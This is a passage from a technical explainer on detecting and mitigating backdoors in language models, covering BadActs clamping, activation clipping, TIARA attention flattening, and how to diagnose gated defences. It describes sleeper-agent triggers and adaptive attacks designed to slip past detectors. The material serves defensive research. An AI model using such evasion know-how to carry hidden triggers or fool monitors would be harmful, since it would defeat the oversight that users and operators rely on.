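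When there are many small groups, the worst rate among them may be high by luck. Suppose a gate has a true false positive rate of 1% on each of 20 kinds of prompt, and the defender tests 100 prompts of each kind. The chance that at least one kind shows a rate of 4% or more is still about 31%. The defender should test the worst group again on new prompts before acting on the result.

The defender can base near-misses on how Haselhorst and colleagues built their backdoored models. Some of their backdoors fire only when several conditions hold at once, so a near-miss can meet one condition and fail another. One example for the sleeper agent is a coding request from another year. Another backdoor is more likely to fire the more racist the prompt is, so it has no sharp boundary between triggered and clean inputs. The defender can run the undefended model ten times on each borderline prompt and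 report prompts that occasionally trigger the backdoor as a separate group.

The test should also include prompts that discuss the trigger. A security engineer might paste in an article about sleeper agents and ask for a summary. If the trigger is a fixed string and the article quotes it, the backdoor may fire, and steering the answer would then be correct. If the backdoor does not fire, a flag from the probe is a false positive.

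A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run the triggered half of this test. They can plant their own backdoor in a copy of the model and test the whole defence on it, but the result will be informative only if the real backdoor works in a similar way.

### A gated defence tested on text classifiers

In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both steps of a gated defence together on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained here to classify texts. The first step scores a text's hidden states to decide whether it looks triggered, and the second changes the hidden states of flagged texts. The defender needs a small set of clean texts but does not need to know the trigger.

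BERT has 12 layers with 768 numbers in each hidden state, which gives 9,216 numbers, or neurons, in all. Yi and colleagues compute each neuron's average μ and standard deviation σ over the clean texts. The score for a new text, called the neuron activation state (NAS), is the share of neurons with ordinary values:

NAS = (number of neurons between μ − 3σ and μ + 3σ) / 9,216

If clean values follow a bell curve, 99.7% of them fall within three standard deviations, so a typical clean text has about 25 neurons outside the range. A text with 200 neurons outside it would score 97.8%. BadActs flags texts that score below a threshold, which the defender sets by choosing what share of the clean validation texts to flag. Yi and colleagues use 20% by default.

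A score that counts neurons doesn't need the covariance that makes distance-based scores hard to estimate. Its AUROC ranged from 85.4% to 99.8% across 16 combinations of dataset and attack, with an average of 95.8%. DAN, a distance-based detector, averaged 86.1%.

The second step clamps each neuron to an interval:

r' = min(max(r, low), high)

Here r is the neuron's value. If the interval runs from −1 to 2, a value of 5 becomes 2 and a value of 1.4 stays the same. Yi and colleagues search for the narrowest intervals that keep accuracy on the clean validation texts within a chosen margin of the original, for example 3%. Clamping needs no steering direction, so it suits a defender who has never seen the trigger.

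The four datasets were SST-2 (film reviews), YELP (customer reviews), HSOL (offensive comments) and Agnews (news articles). The backdoor made the model label negative reviews as positive, toxic comments as harmless, or any news as sport. Two of the four attacks used visible triggers, either rare strings such as "cf" or the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". The other two rewrote the whole text, either with a particular sentence structure or in the style of the Bible.

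### What the threshold sweep found

Yi and colleagues varied the share of clean validation texts that the detector flags and averaged the results over all 16 combinations. The no-defence row averages their separate results for the undefended models. The last column comes from the formula for a gated model's ASR, assuming that the triggers the gate catches and those it misses respond alike.

| Clean validation texts flagged | Clean accuracy | ASR | Implied share of triggers caught |
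|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 93.47% | 97.16% | 0% |
| 10% | 93.33% | 27.19% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 93.10% | 23.90% | 97.9% |
| 30% | 92.86% | 23.09% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 92.63% | 22.65% | 99.5% |
| All (always-on clamping) | 90.71% | 22.31% | 100% |

A perfect gate would have the clean accuracy of the undefended models, 93.47%, and the ASR of always-on clamping, 22.31%. At the default setting, the real gate is within 0.4 points of that accuracy and 1.6 points of that ASR. On equal numbers of triggered and clean texts, it fires on 59% of them. A random gate that fired equally often would have an ASR of about 53% and a clean accuracy of about 91.8%. The detector therefore works well, and most of the remaining attacks succeed even with clamping on.

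Some of those attacks may have little to do with the backdoor. Rewriting a text can make it hard to classify, even for a model that nobody has tampered with. Yi and colleagues found that clean models labelled 85.1% of the triggered texts correctly on average, compared with 73.7% for backdoored models defended with BadActs. When the attack changed the sentence structure of offensive comments, the defended models had a reported ASR of 46.3%, but clean models made the same kind of mistake on 39.7% of the texts.

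The loss of clean accuracy grows almost linearly between 10% and 40% flagged, by 0.23 or 0.24 points for every additional 10 percentage points. Flagging the first 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points, while going from 40% to 100% lowered it by another 1.92, more than the 1.40 the linear trend would predict.

If clamping harmed all clean texts equally, flagging 20% of them would cause 20% of the full 2.76-point loss, or 0.55 points. The measured loss was 0.37, so clamping did less harm to the clean texts the gate flagged first than to the average clean text. This is the opposite of the earlier worry that steering might hurt flagged clean inputs most. The model may already have mislabelled many of these unusual texts, so clamping had fewer correct answers to change, though Yi and colleagues did not test this.

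The average also combines datasets with very different losses. Always-on clamping lowered clean accuracy by 5.9 points on the film reviews and 3.8 on the customer reviews, and the gate cut these losses to 0.5 and 0.7 points. On the offensive comments, always-on clamping did not lower clean accuracy.

Each further increase in the share of texts flagged lowers the ASR by less. Raising the share from 10% to 20% lowers the ASR by 3.29 points and clean accuracy by 0.23 points. With one triggered text in 10,000, this is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least as much harm as about 700 wrong labels. Raising the share from 30% to 40% lowers clean accuracy by the same amount but the ASR by only 0.44 points, so a successful attack would have to do at least as much harm as about 5,200 wrong labels to justify it.

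Even the strictest setting in the sweep flags one clean text in ten, which is too many for a gate meant to catch a rare trigger. At a false positive rate of 1%, the bell-curve formula with an AUROC of 95.8% gives a true positive rate of about 55% and an ASR of about 56%. These estimates are probably a little pessimistic, because at a false positive rate of 10% the formula gives a true positive rate of 88%, while the sweep implies 93.5%. Even so, BadActs would lose much of its protection at the strict threshold that a chatbot would need.

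### What may not carry over to text generation

BERT gives one label for each short text, so the damage from clamping can be measured by counting wrong labels. A text-generating model may write hundreds of tokens, and clamping could make its answer vaguer or less coherent without causing an obvious mistake. BadActs also learns its intervals from clean texts for one narrow task, to protect accuracy on that task. A chatbot's ordinary prompts range from recipes to legal contracts, so its clean activation values would vary much more, and the wider intervals needed to cover them would remove less of the backdoor.

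The score also uses all 12 layers, so the model has to finish a full pass before the gate can decide, and a flagged text then needs a second pass with clamping. This is practical for a small classifier, but in a text-generating model the gate would have to check the prompt before the first token of the answer. Finally, the attackers poisoned 20% of the training data, which may have left a stronger mark on the hidden states than a lower rate would.

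Work on detection, at least, has moved to larger models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadActs as its closest relative among detectors that read hidden states while the model runs. The paper's method monitors how much the hidden state changes between neighbouring layers, and is tested on seven attacks from *BackdoorLLM*. It detects misbehavior but does not steer the model.

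Yi and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the defence works and train the backdoor so that triggered texts look more like clean ones inside the model. On the film reviews, this lowered the defended model's accuracy on triggered texts by 1 to 14 points, depending on the attack. They concluded that BadActs resists such attacks, because some neurons still had unusual values. But their figures for the ordinary attacks in this test match those for always-on clamping, so they appear to have run it without the gate. The test therefore shows that clamping still works reasonably well against these attackers, but not whether the detector does.

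### Clipping and correcting in image classifiers

Clamping in BadActs resembles an earlier defence for image classifiers. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of clean images to choose upper limits for a network's activations. One version applies the limits to every image. The other runs both the original and the clipped network and compares their margins, where the margin is the gap between the score of the original network's chosen class and that of the highest-scoring other class. A trigger tends to produce an unusually large margin, which clipping reduces. If the margin falls by more than it does for 99.5% of clean images, the defence replaces the original label with the clipped network's highest-scoring other class.

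On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the undefended networks had an average ASR of 96.4% over six attacks and a clean accuracy of 90.8%. Clipping every image lowered ASR to 6.7% and clean accuracy to 88.0%, while clipping with detection lowered them to 1.3% and 88.6%. Ordinarily a gate can't have a lower ASR than the same intervention applied to every input, because the gate can only miss triggers. This one can because it also rules out the label that the attacker wanted. A text-generating model doesn't choose from a short list of labels.

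The drop in clean accuracy also shows that the gate fired too often. The original network handles every image that the detector clears, so only flagged images can lose a correct label. A drop of 2.2 points means that the detector flagged at least 2.2% of clean images on average, more than four times its nominal rate of 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that the real rate may differ from the nominal one because they estimate normal variation from few images. Anyone testing a gate can use the drop in clean accuracy as a lower bound on the share of clean inputs that the gate flags.

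A more recent method, *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), also repairs the internal representations of a backdoored network while it runs. It starts from inputs that another system has already flagged and treats them all as poisoned. That is a reasonable way to study the repair, but it can't measure the repair's effect on clean inputs flagged by mistake.

### Gated defences on text-generating models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a probe with a steering vector on a backdoored text-generating model and measure the result, although a recent or obscure one could exist. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reports steering and a trigger classifier as separate experiments. Zhong and colleagues present CS-ADS as a steering method, and their summary mentions no gate. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* combines a gate with steering,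 but it targets toxic text.

*Defusing the Trigger* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test. Its method, TIARA, gates a change to the model's attention instead of adding a vector to its hidden states. When a model processes a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones. Fan and colleagues found that when a backdoor fires, some heads put unusually large weights on a few words. Fan and colleagues exclude punctuation and blank tokens because normal models often put a lot of weight there too.

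TIARA measures the concentration as

C = ln(n) − H

where n is the number of words or word pieces available and H is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when the weights are equal. For four words with weights of 0.25 each, C is 0. For weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.80. TIARA averages the few highest values in each head and turns the result into a graded gate between 0 and 1. The gate is close to 1 if the head's concentration is high in itself or much higher than that of other heads in the layer. A second gate picks out the concentrated tokens within the head.

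The intervention then flattens the weights by raising them to a power below 1 and rescaling them to the same total. With a power of 0.5, the weights in the example become 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14. TIARA also moves some weight from punctuation to words. This all happens while the model processes the prompt, so no second pass is needed.

The tests covered Llama 3 8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with four kinds of attack and three sets of prompts. Fan and colleagues tuned the method for each model on 500 clean prompts and then kept the settings fixed. The average ASR fell from 96.9% to 11.5%, and the largest loss on any clean dataset was 3.8 points. In a blind comparison of answers to clean prompts, a judge rated TIARA's worse in 8.5% to 19% of cases and equal or better in the rest.

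They also compared gated and always-on versions of a simpler intervention that only flattens the weights, using school maths problems and one attack on Llama 3 8B.

| Version | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.4% | 81.7% |
| Always-on flattening, gentle | 37.8% | 80.5% |
| Gated flattening, gentle | 19.3% | 80.4% |
| Always-on flattening, strong | 10.8% | 71.6% |
| Gated flattening, strong | 11.0% | 75.4% |
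| Full TIARA | 10.5% | 80.5% |

At equal clean accuracy, the gate roughly halved the ASR. At equal ASR, it reduced the accuracy loss by 3.8 points, but the model was still 6.3 points less accurate than with no defence. The full method lost only 1.2 points. The gate helped considerably on a backdoored text-generating model, but a better intervention mattered at least as much.

Fan and colleagues also tested a version of the random gate. They kept the number of changed attention rows and the total size of the changes fixed, and varied only which rows TIARA altered. Changing the rows with the highest risk scores left an average ASR of 10.6%, compared with 61.4% for random rows and 87.6% for the lowest-risk rows. This is good evidence that the gate selects rows well, at least for backdoors that work through concentrated attention. Against a backdoor that acts mainly through how tokens are routed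 among a model's many specialised parts, TIARA reduced the ASR only from 97.8% to 64.2%.

The gate worked less well on long prompts. Between 512 and 32,000 tokens, the share of attention rows it changed needlessly rose from 0.55% to 6.2%, and the accuracy loss it caused rose from 1.3 to 5.6 points. Attackers who designed the backdoor with the defence in mind also raised the attack success rate, from 10.5% to 15.3% and 26.6% in the two milder attempts. Stronger attempts raised it to between 43% and 62%, but they made the backdoor less reliable and the model visibly worse at maths, which might have revealed the attack.

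These results show that the comparison can be run on a backdoored text-generating model. They don't establish how well a linear probe and a steering vector would do, because TIARA uses neither.

### Tracing a symptom to its cause

The five versions, together with a log of the gate's decisions, narrow down most faults.

- High ASR with few flags usually means that the gate is missing triggers. The defender can confirm this by checking that the perfect gate has a low ASR. If the missed triggers score just below the threshold, lowering it will help. If they score the same as clean prompts, the probe needs better training examples, another layer or another token. If the probe scores them correctly in an offline test but the live gate stays off, the trigger is probably reaching the model where the gate doesn't look, such as in a file that arrives later or a cached part of the prompt.

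- High ASR with many flags usually means that the gate fires and the steering fails, as it did in the Llama sleeper-agent experiment. Always-on steering will then have a high ASR as well, and the remedy is a different direction, layer or strength. The defender should first check which prompts the gate is flagging. A gate with its comparison reversed might flag 99% of clean prompts and 5% of triggered ones, which looks like a busy gate with useless steering. If always-on steering works, the comparison is the first thing to inspect. It is also worth measuring how often a clean model shows the same behaviour, since no steering will remove errors that the trigger text causes by itself.

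- Degraded answers on one topic suggest that the topic resembles the trigger. If the gate flags that topic far more than others, the defender should add prompts about it to the probe's clean examples and set the threshold again. If the gate flags it at the normal rate, the steering may be unusually harmful there, which a comparison of steered and unsteered answers on that topic will show. If the answers are poor even when the gate is off, the fault lies in the model.

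- Drift after a model update calls for a fixed set of test prompts, which the defender scores before and after. If the scores of the same prompts have moved, the update has changed the hidden states, and the probe, threshold and steering vector all need rebuilding. If they haven't, a change in the flag rate comes from the users' prompts. Fewer flags are not necessarily good news. Suppose the update lowers every score by half a standard deviation. The example gate's false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.24%, which looks like an improvement, but its true positive rate falls from 95% to 87%. The defender would see the second change only by running the triggered prompts again.
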